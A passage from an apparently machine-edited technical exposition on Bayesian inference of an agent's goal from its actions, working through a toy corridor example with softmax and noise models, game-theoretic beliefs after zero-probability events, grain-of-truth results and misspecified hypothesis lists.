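If nobody can reopen the gate, an agent that wants A loses 1 on every turn forever. Turning back then has a Q-value of minus infinity, so its softmax probability is exactly zero for any positive β. The softmax policy is also undefined after the gate has locked, because every action has a Q-value of minus infinity and the formula gives 0/0. The observer has to decide separately what a trapped agent does. If it assumes such an agent acts at random, uniform noise lets the inference continue. Another step left has probability 1/3 under A and 1/30 under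 B, so the odds of A over B rise tenfold.

Discounting makes the loss from the dead end finite, but the size of that loss depends on γ, which describes the agent's patience and has little to do with how likely it is to make mistakes. With γ = 0.9, losing 1 per turn forever adds up to −10, so turning back from cell −2 is 9 worse than going on and has a probability of about one in 10,000. With γ = 0.99, turning back is 99 worse, and its probability falls to about e⁻⁹⁹.

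A planner with a limited search budget can walk into a dead end because it hasn't searched far enough ahead to find it, like the agents that wasted a key in the gem maze. An observer who models such a planner can assign this mistake quite a high probability, however serious the consequences.

Uniform noise limits the damage from a single action, but it also limits what the observer can learn from one. In the corridor with ε = 0.1, no action can change the odds by more than a factor of 28. This is a poor assumption for the tiger game, where a careful player would almost never open a door at random. Some researchers combine the two kinds of noise. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* does this for a task with four possible actions:

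P(a | s) = ε/4 + (1 − ε) × softmax probability of a.

With three actions, ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the corridor version gives A a probability of 0.847 after the actions left, left, right. Small mistakes remain more likely than large ones, and no action has a probability below 0.033.

### Zeros that come from the computer

Underflow can make a program compute zero for a quantity that is actually positive. The usual 64-bit number format cannot hold positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a computer evaluates exp(−746) as zero.

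Underflow can occur even when the agent does nothing unusual. If A is 800 cells away, the three Q-values under A are −800, −801 and −802. At β = 1, all three exponentials underflow and the program divides zero by zero, although the correct probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Subtracting the largest Q-value from each before taking exponentials solves this. The values become 0, −1 and −2, and the probabilities don't change.

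Long sequences cause a similar problem. If an agent takes the best action every time, each with probability 0.665, the product still falls below the range of the format within 2,000 steps. The observer can avoid this by adding logarithms:

S(h) = log P(h) + log P(a₁ | s₁, h) + … + log P(aₙ | sₙ, h).

To recover the posteriors, it subtracts the largest score M from every score, takes exponentials and divides by their sum:

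P(h | actions) = exp(S(h) − M) / Σ exp(S(k) − M), summed over all hypotheses k.

With the softmax policy, the scores for left, left, right are −3.92 for A and −5.92 for B. Subtracting the larger score from both gives 0 and −2, so the posterior for A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881.

Logarithms also keep hypotheses that have become extremely improbable. If the odds against A reach 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1, a program that stores ordinary probabilities rounds A's probability to zero, where it stays. On the log scale, A's score is about 921 lower than B's, and later steps can still raise it. But logarithms don't help when a probability is exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and if every hypothesis has that score, the differences between them are undefined.

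### An agent without a goal

Adding a random agent to the list guarantees that some hypothesis always gives the observed action a positive probability. Suppose A and B have priors of 0.45 each and the random agent has 0.1. Under strict optimality, the steps have these effects on the scores:

| Step | Score for A | Score for B | Score for the random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.45 | 0 | 0.033 |
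| Left | 0.45 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

The random agent ends up with all the probability, even if its prior was one in a million, because it is the only hypothesis left. If the agent then walked straight to A and stayed there, the observer would still conclude that it had got there by chance.

The strict-optimality rule causes this failure, and a random agent doesn't cause it when the other hypotheses use a softmax policy. With the same priors and β = 1, the actions left, left, right give posteriors of 0.745 for A, 0.101 for B and 0.154 for the random agent. Later actions can still raise any of the three. Miura and Zilberstein include a random agent for a different purpose, to measure how purposeful behaviour looks to an observer. If all three hypotheses in their maze started with equal probability, the step south, a poor move for either goal, would raise the random agent's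 probability from 0.33 to about 0.46.

More realistically, an agent might act randomly only for a while, when distracted. *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker with two states. When engaged, they follow their usual policy, and in the random state they pick any action with equal probability. After each choice, they have some chance of switching to the other state.

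Suppose the corridor agent starts engaged with probability 0.9, loses focus after a step with probability 0.1 and regains it with probability 0.5. Even if the agent always acts optimally when engaged, observing the actions left, left, right gives goal A a posterior probability of 0.90. If the goal is A, the agent must have been distracted on the third step, but the observer doesn't have to assume that it was distracted on the first two or will stay distracted.

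Li and colleagues show that uniform noise is a special case of this model in which the two switching probabilities add up to 1, so being distracted on one choice doesn't change the probability of being distracted on the next. A permanently random agent is the opposite extreme, in which both switching probabilities are zero.

In simulations with long lapses of attention, a model with constant noise overestimated the noise in the engaged periods, and the switching model recovered the learner's characteristics more accurately. The benefit was smaller when Li and colleagues compared the models on four sets of real choices made by people or animals. The switching model fitted significantly better at the group level in two sets, and the median improvement in the fit measure was between 0.16% and 1.21%, though it was much larger for a few individuals. These were learning tasks with no hidden goal,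 so the results show that lapses can come in runs, but not how much modelling them would help an observer infer a goal.

### Goals that change

If the agent's goal can change after any step, strict optimality no longer leads to 0/0. After two steps left, the observer is certain that the goal was A, but allows a small chance that it has since become B. If the agent then steps right, which is impossible under A, all the probability moves to B, whether the chance of a change was one in ten or one in a billion.

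Such an observer always infers the goal from the latest step. When choosing between the two goals, it is therefore equivalent to a strict version of the motion-cue heuristic that Baker and colleagues tested in their mazes. An agent that keeps stumbling on its way to A would appear to change goals twice per stumble, away from A and then back.

If the model allows slips as well as goal changes, its conclusion depends on how likely a goal change is. Suppose the agent has uniform noise with ε = 0.1 and switches goals after each step with probability 0.01. After left, left, right, the posterior probability that A is the current goal is 0.75, because a slip to the right (probability 0.033) is more likely than a change of goal. With a switching probability of 0.05, the posterior falls to 0.39. The next step helps distinguish a slip from a change of goal. With a switching probability of 0.01, another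 step right reduces the posterior for A to 0.10, while a step left raises it to 0.99.

The observer must also decide which goal to infer. When the agent in Alanqary and colleagues' model briefly confuses its goal with a similar one, the observer still tries to infer the original goal. Suppose the corridor agent has a 20% chance before each step of confusing A and B or, if already confused, of recovering. It otherwise acts strictly optimally. An agent that originally wanted A produces left, left, right if it becomes confused just before the third step, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. One that originally wanted B must become confused before the first step, stay confused for the second and recover before the third, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. The original goal was therefore A with probability 0.8, although the agent is certainly heading for B now.

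### Adding the evidence instead of multiplying it

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied Bayesian updating when an agent's type can change. They call the ordinary version, which multiplies the action probabilities, the product posterior. It eventually gives correct predictions if the agent has one fixed type, that type is on the list of hypothesised types, and every type on the list has a positive prior.

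The Bayesian update can fail when the player's type changes during the game. In one example, one type always plays action X and another always plays action Y, and the game selects one of them with equal probability before each turn. Once the player has used both actions, the posterior is undefined because neither type could have produced both. This happens even though the observer has the correct list of types and the player has made no mistakes, because the update assumes that one type produced all the actions.

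The sum posterior replaces the product with a sum:

P(h | actions) ∝ P(h) × [P(a₁ | s₁, h) + P(a₂ | s₂, h) + … + P(aₙ | sₙ, h)].

In the example with X and Y, each type's share of the total approaches 1/2, which is correct. In the corridor under strict optimality, the actions left, left, right give A a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and B a total of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so A's posterior is 2/3.

That number estimates how often the agent has each goal, not the probability that it wants A now. It also does not depend on the order of the steps, so right, left, left gives 2/3 too, although an observer who expects lasting changes of goal would interpret the two walks differently.

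The sum posterior can also be wrong when the type never changes. Suppose the true type always plays X and another type plays X or Y with equal probability. After n turns, the true type's total is n and the other's is n/2, so their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3 however long the observer watches. The product posterior would put the odds at 2ⁿ to 1 in favor of the true type, or more than 1,000 to 1 after ten turns.

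Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the correct shares if two quantities approach zero as the interaction continues:

- The average overlap measures how far different types predict the same actions. For each step, the observer averages the probabilities that the types gave to the observed action, or records zero if fewer than two types allowed it. It then averages over all the steps.
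- The average stochasticity measures how random the types are. For each type and step, the observer computes (1 − probability of the type's most likely action) / (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of actions. It then averages over types and steps. The result is 0 if every type is deterministic and 1 if every type picks uniformly.

In the example with the wrong limit, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5. In the corridor with strict optimality, both are zero because the optimal steps for the two goals always differ. But with softmax policies at β = 1, the stochasticity is about 0.50. If the agent always wanted A and the corridor were long enough, the sum posterior for A would settle at 0.74 instead of 1, so adding is a poor repair for an agent that makes slips.

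Albrecht and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable because learning agents often explore at first and become more predictable later, and because a list of very similar types wastes computing time. The argument about similar types doesn't carry over well to goal inference. Two goals in the same direction predict the same steps, but the observer can't drop one of them just because they overlap.

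The theorem also requires equal priors when the type changes, although its statement doesn't mention them. The formula multiplies each total by its prior, and further observations don't reduce the effect of that factor. An observer that starts with A at 0.9 and watches an agent divide its steps equally between left and right will stay close to 0.9, although the correct share is 0.5.

With several agents, the sum posterior can miss correlations between their goals. Suppose two agents keep switching between two goals but always want opposite ones. An observer who adds up each agent's record separately gives a quarter of the probability to each combination, including the two that never occur. Albrecht and colleagues' correlated posterior solves this by multiplying the agents' probabilities within each step and then adding the results over time. It needs a total for every combination of types,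 so the number of totals grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Beliefs after zero-probability events in game theory

Game theorists encountered the same problem while studying equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Some moves have probability zero in equilibrium. Whether a player is right to avoid such a move depends on how the others would respond, which depends on what they would believe after seeing the move. Bayes' rule can't provide that belief, because it would have to divide by zero.

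Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with this by supposing that players have a small chance of taking any action by mistake. A strategy must remain optimal when the other players might make these rare mistakes. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, applied similar reasoning to beliefs. Their sequential equilibrium specifies what each player believes at every point in the game, including points that the players should never reach. These beliefs must be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every action has a positive probability, as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

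In the corridor, an agent that wants A must make one mistake to go left, left, right, and an agent that wants B must make two. If each wrong action has probability δ, the odds of A over B are (1 − 2δ)/δ, which is 28 to 1 when δ is 1/30 and 998 to 1 when δ is 0.001. As δ approaches zero, the posterior probability of A approaches 1.

This conclusion depends on all the mistakes being about equally likely, which consistency does not require. *Characterizing Consistency with Monomials* (Streufert, 2007) gives an equivalent definition of consistency. Each action has an order of smallness, which is 0 if the player uses it in equilibrium and a positive integer if it is a mistake. The orders add up along a path, and the player believes only in the paths with the lowest total. Streufert's example is a parent who hears giggling from the room of identical twins, both of whom should be asleep. The parent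 may consistently blame the second girl alone, by giving her giggling a lower order than her sister's. But the parent can't conclude that both were giggling, because that path contains two mistakes, which gives it a higher total than either girl giggling alone.

If every mistake in the corridor has order 1, the totals for left, left, right are 1 under A and 2 under B, so A is certain. If turning back from A has order 3 instead, B is certain. If it has order 2, the totals are equal, and the observer can consistently give A any probability between 0 and 1, depending on the exact rates at which the mistakes disappear.

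Under the softmax policy, these orders depend on cost. As β grows, the probability of a mistake shrinks like exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is the best Q-value minus the chosen action's. The total shortfall is then 2 for A and 4 for B, which favours A. With the gate that costs 98 to reopen, the totals are 100 and 4, which favours B.

Another solution makes conditional probabilities the starting point. A conditional probability system assigns a probability to X given Y for every possible event Y, including events that have probability zero. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, used such systems to require that players never expect to gain by manipulation, even after a zero-probability event. The main constraint is the chain rule: if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z, then

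P(X | Z) = P(X | Y) × P(Y | Z).

For the corridor, let Z be everything that could happen, Y the walk left, left, right, and X the same walk by an agent that wants A. Under strict optimality, P(X | Z) and P(Y | Z) are both zero, so the rule becomes 0 = P(X | Y) × 0. Any value of P(X | Y) satisfies this equation, so the observer may give A any probability after the surprising step, but must use Bayes' rule again from then on. If the observer chose a value between 0 and 1, another step left makes A certain and another step right makes B certain.

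*Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) argues that this freedom is useful because mistakes can have a common cause. In its example, three firms decide whether to invest, and each investor receives the number of investors minus 1.5. The first two firms choose at the same time, and the third sees only the second's choice. All three invest in equilibrium. If the second firm unexpectedly stays out, the third must still believe that the first invested under sequential equilibrium, which treats mistakes as independent. A conditional probability system allows the third firm to suspect that a shock affected both of the others, and therefore to stay out too.

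Merotto and Wolitzky show that an observer can represent such beliefs by giving each possibility a rank, or degree of disbelief, and a probability relative to others with the same rank. Of the possibilities that fit the observations, only those with the lowest rank count. In the corridor, a single slip by an agent heading for A might have rank 1, and two independent slips by an agent heading for B might have rank 2. But if the agent heading for B took both steps left to walk in the sun, the two steps have one cause and together might also have rank 1. The observer would then have to compare the probabilities of the slip and the detour.

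Trembles can also represent unusual players. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) adds probability-zero moves by nature to the start of a game and studies when the presence of other types of player changes the predictions. We could add the corridor's random agent this way, with a prior that shrinks to zero. If agents with goals never slip, the random agent would still have a posterior probability of 1 after left, left, right, because no other hypothesis allows that walk.

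*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) compares conditional probabilities with two alternatives. One gives mistakes infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If mistakes are equally likely, A's posterior after left, left, right is infinitely close to 1 but below it, so B can recover. The other alternative uses an ordered list of probability distributions. The observer uses the first until something happens that has probability 0 under it, and then uses the next.

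An observer in the corridor could put strict optimality first on the list and the softmax policy second. After left, left, it would be certain of A. The step right would rule out strict optimality, so the observer would apply the softmax policy to the whole walk and lower A to 0.881. This method keeps the sharp predictions of strict optimality for as long as they hold, but it uses the softmax policy only after strict optimality has ruled out every goal. If an agent that wants A steps right by mistake on its first move, the observer stays certain of B until the agent turns back. The observer then applies the softmax policy, which puts both goals at 0.5.

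## When the true model is not on the list

An observer who allows for mistakes can still go wrong if the agent's goal isn't on the list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals.

How much it matters that the true model is missing depends on whether the observer wants to know the agent's goal or only to predict its next moves. Accurate prediction requires less than identifying the goal, and game theorists have worked out conditions that guarantee it.

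### The grain of truth

Let μ be the true probability distribution over everything the agent might ever do. Let ν be the observer's distribution, which averages the predictions of its hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, defines two conditions that link them:

- Absolute continuity: every event that has probability zero under ν also has probability zero under μ.
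- Grain of truth: ν = λμ + (1 − λ)μ′, for some λ between 0 and 1 and some distribution μ′.

An observer who gives the true hypothesis a prior of 0.01 has a grain of truth, with λ = 0.01. A grain of truth guarantees absolute continuity, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the corridor runs on forever to the right, and the agent picks cell k with probability 1/2ᵏ, walks there and stays. The observer expects this behaviour but gives cell k a probability of 2/3ᵏ. It rules out nothing the agent might do, so absolute continuity holds. But its probability for cell 20 is about 1,700 times too low, and the error grows without limit for more distant cells, so no positive λ satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

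Either condition is enough for the observer's predictions to eventually become accurate. With probability 1, for any margin ε, there is a time after which the observer's probability for every future event is within ε of the true probability. Levy traces this result to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied it to players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. If the true course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's beliefs, then, with probability 1, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-equilibrium and stays that close. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players may move from one such equilibrium to another.

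Levy proved that play need not approach an exact equilibrium, even when the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. In his six-player game, the players sometimes overestimate by δ³ the chance that one of them will choose a certain action, where δ shrinks from one occasion to the next. This error leads four of the players to change their own action probabilities by δ. The errors shrink fast enough to preserve the grain of truth, but the changes in behaviour shrink so slowly that play never resembles that of any exact equilibrium.

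An observer can also predict well without absolute continuity. Suppose an agent steps left with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over all values of that probability. The long-run frequency of left steps is certain to be 0.7, but the observer gives zero probability to that exact value, so absolute continuity fails. Still, after seeing 70 left steps in 100, the observer predicts another left step with probability 71/102, or about 0.696, and its prediction approaches 0.7 as it sees more of the agent's actions.

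### Prediction without identification

Albrecht and colleagues obtain their theorem about the product posterior by extending Kalai and Lehrer's prediction result to games where the state changes. Even when the agent's type is on the list, the observer may learn to predict the agent's actions accurately without identifying its type.

In one example, an agent cooperates as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, the agent switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is the first type and 0.5 if it is the second. If the two types are initially equally likely and the agent switches immediately after the observer's first defection, the posterior for the second type rises to 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. It stays there because both types behave the same way from then on. The observer therefore predicts every later action correctly but never becomes certain of the agent's type.

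If the observer never defects, the posterior stays at 0.5. The observer predicts continued cooperation perfectly but still doesn't know how the agent would respond to a defection. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for the actions the observer actually takes.

The creators of interactive POMDPs later extended Kalai and Lehrer's result to that framework, as Albrecht and colleagues note, but had difficulty finding initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth.

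### Two players who model each other

If the agent ignores the observer, the observer can obtain a grain of truth by listing enough hypotheses. This is harder when the agent and observer are each learning about the other and acting on what they learn, because each one's best response depends on its own list of hypotheses, and the other's list must include that response.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the true model is on the list. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player's list of possible opponents contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief over this list is also on the list, so each player's list contains the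 other's true strategy. If the players add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, showed how general the problem is. For a large class of two-player games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together:

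- Learnability: the players learn to predict the course of play whenever both use strategies that the other anticipated.
- Diversity: the sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough, for instance because they include simple variations on their own members.
- Consistency: each player has a best response within its set.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. Suppose each believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability in every round. If the first player always chooses heads, its list of possible opponents includes one that always chooses tails. Against that opponent, the first player would learn to expect tails, and always choosing heads would no longer be a best response. Every strategy on the first player's own list has such an opponent. Nachbar calls it the strategy's "evil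 twin", according to *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022).

Norman objects that players need to learn only the play that sensible opponents would produce. In many coordination games, an evil twin harms itself as well as its opponent, so an optimizing player would never behave that way. If the observer doesn't have to learn such play, the three conditions no longer conflict in many of these games. They still conflict in matching pennies, where the twin gains whatever its opponent loses.

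*Impossibility of predicting* (2012), by Foster and Young, describes very simple games with uncertain payoffs in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever their priors or learning rules. In matching pennies, for example, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. A small random change to the payoffs makes an exact tie infinitely unlikely, so neither player randomizes. But if each could predict the other, the one about to lose would switch, so they cannot both predict correctly.

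### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best response to any reasonable prior over the class.

The construction uses a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if that given program also queries the oracle. If a program queries which output it is more likely to produce and then produces the other, the oracle avoids a paradox by returning each answer with equal probability. The program's two outputs are then equally likely, so neither answer is false.

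Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on players who don't know the game. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever come to play approximately as in an ε-equilibrium.

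The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating one part of the diversity condition. That part requires every randomized strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that always picks an action to which the randomized strategy gives more than some minimum probability. The new class contains a randomized strategy with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here because the class is countable, which rules out perturbing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

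When the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough for them to act well. A Bayesian player may avoid a harmless action because it believes the action is disastrous, and so never learn otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1.

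These results give little guidance on building an observer. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that converge on the right ones, but nobody knows at any given moment how close they are. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify. They suggest that this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for a single agent predicting itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies self-prediction with reflective oracles and a new variant of them.

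Another proposal is to allow partial models as hypotheses. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests doing this with infra-Bayesianism. In the corridor, "the agent never goes to the right of cell 0" would be a partial model, because it rules out some behaviour without giving probabilities for the rest.

### What the posterior does instead

Without a grain of truth, the posterior usually settles on whichever listed hypothesis is closest to the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent takes action a with probability q(a) at every step, independently of earlier steps, and hypothesis h predicts it with probability p(a | h). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far h is from the truth:

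D(h) = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a | h)), summed over all actions a.

The divergence D(h) is zero if hypothesis h is exactly right and positive otherwise. On average, each step adds D(k) − D(h) to the logarithm of the odds of h over k, so even a small difference produces overwhelming odds if the observer watches for long enough. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If several tie, it may never concentrate on just one of them.

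The corridor shows both outcomes. Steps left and right cancel in the softmax update, so the softmax observer's posterior depends only on where the agent is now. With β = 1 and equal priors, the odds of A over B are e⁻²ˣ when the agent is at cell x, between the goals.

Suppose the agent wants to be at cell 0 and stays there. The odds remain 1 to 1, so A and B keep posteriors of 0.5. This looks like a lack of evidence, although the agent has already provided plenty. If the agent instead wants cell −1, it steps left once and then stays put. The step raises the posterior for A to 0.881, where it remains however long the agent stays, because A and B give the same probability to staying put.

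If the list included a random agent, that hypothesis would fit the agent at cell 0 better than A or B. A random agent stays put with probability 1/3, compared with 0.245 under A or B, so each turn multiplies the odds of the random hypothesis against either goal by 1.36. After 20 turns, the factor is about 480, and the observer would be nearly certain that the agent is random, even though it has done the same thing 20 times in a row. A hypothesis that the agent always stays put would make those 20 turns about 3.5 billion times more likely than the random hypothesis does.

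The closest hypothesis isn't always the most useful either. In a much longer corridor, with the goals far away at each end, an agent might drift left, stepping left on 50% of turns, staying put on 30% and stepping right on 20%.

| Agent's behaviour | Divergence of A | Divergence of B | Divergence of the random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays put | 1.408 | 1.408 | 1.099 |
| Drifts left | 0.078 | 0.678 | 0.069 |

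If the list contains only A and B, the observer quickly becomes certain of A. If the list also includes a random agent, the observer eventually favors the random agent, though it takes about 500 steps for it to become typically 90 times as probable as A. The drifting agent goes left two and a half times as often as it goes right. A predicts this preference for left and the random agent does not, but A predicts steps to the right on only 9% of turns. Each step to the right beyond that counts so heavily against A that, overall, A fits the drifting agent's behavior slightly worse than the random agent does.

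Ties can also make the observer falsely certain of one goal and later of the other. Suppose the agent in the long corridor steps left or right with equal probability. After 100 steps it will typically be about 10 cells from where it started. If it is 10 cells to the left, the odds of A over B are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. If it later wanders to the other side of its starting point, the observer will favour B and may become just as certain of it.

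### Testing a hypothesis on its own

Posterior probabilities only measure how plausible the hypotheses are relative to each other, so the observer needs a separate check of whether any of them fits the actions. One option is to ask how surprising the actions would be if a given hypothesis were true.

At β = 1, an agent heading for A has a probability of 0.245⁴, or about 0.4%, of staying put on its first four turns, and so does an agent heading for B. An observer might decide in advance to check after four turns and reject any hypothesis that made the result less than 1% likely. That observer would reject both goals for the agent at cell 0. Checking after every turn would detect some misfits sooner but would also give more chances for a false alarm.

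The observer needs a test statistic, a number that summarizes the actions and whose usual range it can calculate. The probability of the whole sequence isn't enough by itself, because any particular long sequence is improbable. One candidate is the average logarithm of the actions' probabilities under the hypothesis. An agent that follows the softmax policy for A averages about −0.83 per action. The agent that always stays put averages −1.41, which is too low. An agent that walks straight to a distant A without a mistake averages −0.41, which is too high, because it is more reliable than expected for a β of 1.

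A single statistic can miss a pattern in the agent's actions. In a long corridor, an agent that repeats left, left, stay has an average log-probability of −0.74 per action under A. That is well within A's normal range for about 20 actions, even though the agent follows a fixed cycle and a softmax policy chooses each action independently at random. A second statistic, such as how often the agent stays put after two steps left, would reveal the cycle.

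Albrecht and colleagues developed an automated test that can combine several statistics. The types in their framework can respond to the whole interaction so far, so the normal range of a statistic can change over time. Their algorithm learns the distribution of the test statistic during the interaction, and they prove that the algorithm is correct in the limit. They report high accuracy with little computation.

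Rejecting a hypothesis doesn't provide a better one, and a false hypothesis may still be good enough to act on. Albrecht and colleagues also analyse when an observer can complete its task with incorrect types. They show that a form of optimality still holds if the hypothesised and true types are related by a probabilistic bisimulation. Roughly, this relation matches the situations that can arise under one type with equivalent situations under the other.

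### Inferring β along with the goal

Instead of fixing β, the observer can treat it as unknown and let it measure how far to trust the list of goals. It gives each combination of goal and β a prior and updates them all together:

P(g, β | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(β) × P(a₁ | s₁, g, β) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g, β).

If the agent's actions fit one of the goals well, high values of β become more probable and the predictions sharpen. If the actions fit none of the goals, low values become more probable and the predictions spread out. The next table shows the results in the corridor when β can be 0, 1 or 5, each with a prior of 1/3, and A and B start out equally likely.

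| Actions | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps left | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.594 | 0.928 |
| Stays at cell 0 for 20 turns | 0.998 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 0.500 |
| One step left, then stays put for 19 turns | 0.997 | 0.003 | almost 0 | 0.501 |

The last row is an improvement, because with β fixed at 1 the observer would still give A a probability of 0.881. Learning β removes this false confidence by revealing that neither goal explains the agent's behaviour. A robot sharing a room with a person could use a low β as a warning to leave more space, since no single prediction of where the person will go would be reliable.

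The method has the same flaw as adding a random agent, because an agent with β = 0 is a random agent. The observer can't distinguish an agent that has no goal from one whose goal is missing from the list. After watching the agent stay at cell 0 for 20 turns, the observer still predicts a probability of about 2/3 that the agent will move on the next turn. A low β is therefore good evidence that the list of goals fits badly, but weak evidence that the agent is irrational.

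### Learning a controller of any size

The observer could also learn the agent's behaviour directly instead of listing goals. *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2016) does this with finite-state controllers, in which each internal state (node) has its own probabilities for the agent's actions.

The observer doesn't know how many nodes the agent's controller has, so the prior sets no upper limit. To choose where a transition leads, the algorithm picks an existing node with probability proportional to the number of transitions that already lead there, or a new node with probability proportional to a parameter α. This favours small controllers but allows larger ones when the data support them. The algorithm then samples controllers from the posterior by changing one transition at a time, and occasionally by splitting a node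 or merging two.

The prior also prevents zero probabilities. If the agent has been in a node n times and taken action a on m of those occasions, the probability of a next time is

(m + λ/N) / (n + λ),

where N is the number of actions and λ sets the strength of the prior. This λ is unrelated to the one in the grain of truth. In the corridor, with a single node and λ = 1, an agent that has stayed at cell 0 for 20 turns will stay again with a probability of 0.968. The softmax observer would still say 0.245.

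Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on the tiger game, a maze in which the observer chases the agent, and a task in which it tries to intercept the agent on its way to a safe house. The agents' true controllers had 5, 42 and 36 nodes, respectively. When the observer could see everything the agent did and perceived, 64 steps were enough to learn the tiger player's behaviour almost exactly. In the maze, the learned controllers were smaller than the true one but eventually predicted almost as well. The agent spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of the true controller's nodes, so the observer had little chance to learn about those nodes and could predict well without them.

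A further experiment measured how well the observer performed its own task when it had only noisy information. After 256 observations in the maze, it had gained about 90% of the possible improvement over treating the agent as random. The observer watched first and acted afterwards, and the agents did not react to what it did, so this experiment didn't test the harder case in which both sides learn.

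The drawback of a controller is that it contains no goal. A controller for the agent that wants cell −1 needs only two nodes, one that steps left and one that stays put. If that agent started at cell 2, the controller would predict one step left and then a stop at cell 1, while an observer who knew the goal would predict three steps left.

### Adding goals to the list

The observer can keep goals in the model by listing more of them. Suppose it assumes the agent may want any of the seven cells from −3 to 3, with equal priors and β = 1. Every action has a reward of −1 except staying in the cell the agent wants, which has a reward of 0. Under this model, an agent in the cell it wants stays there with probability 0.787.

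If the agent steps left once, cells −1, −2 and −3 are equally likely goals, at 0.280 each. If it then stays put, the posterior for −1 rises to 0.556 after one turn and 0.928 after three. The original observer, seeing the same behaviour, stays at 0.881 for A indefinitely.

A very long list of goals doesn't necessarily slow learning much. Suppose A has a prior of 0.5 and cell −1 has a prior of one in a million, because the observer is also considering a vast number of other goals. Each turn that the agent stays at −1 multiplies the odds of −1 over A by 3.2, so −1 overtakes A after 12 turns. The main drawback of a long list is the added computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every goal.

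The observer can reduce this computation by starting with a few goals and proposing others as it watches. When the agent stops at cell −1, the observer can add that cell as a goal, calculate how probable the earlier actions were under that goal, and include it in the update. The rejuvenation step in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm similarly proposes goals near the agent's current position. In everyday settings, where nobody can list every goal in advance, a language model could generate candidates, and the observer could then use inverse planning to check them against the actions.

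The observer must still give each new goal the prior it would have had before the agent moved. Otherwise, the observer could always propose that the agent wanted to make exactly the moves it made, in that order. A goal built this way would fit any behaviour perfectly but would not help predict what the agent will do next.

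## What actions cannot reveal

An observer may be unable to learn an agent's goal even with unlimited data and the true hypothesis among those it considers. If two hypotheses give every action the same probability, no observed action can change their relative odds from the prior.

In the simplest case, Ng and Russell pointed out, every reward is zero, so every policy is optimal and the reward is consistent with anything an agent does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their remedy, which was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Using a likelihood also deals with this case. With a zero reward, a softmax agent in the corridor takes each action with probability 1/3, while an agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.665 at β = 1. Each step left roughly doubles the odds of goal A relative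 to the zero reward.

The lasting difficulty comes from rewards that differ from the true one and still predict the same probabilities.

### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

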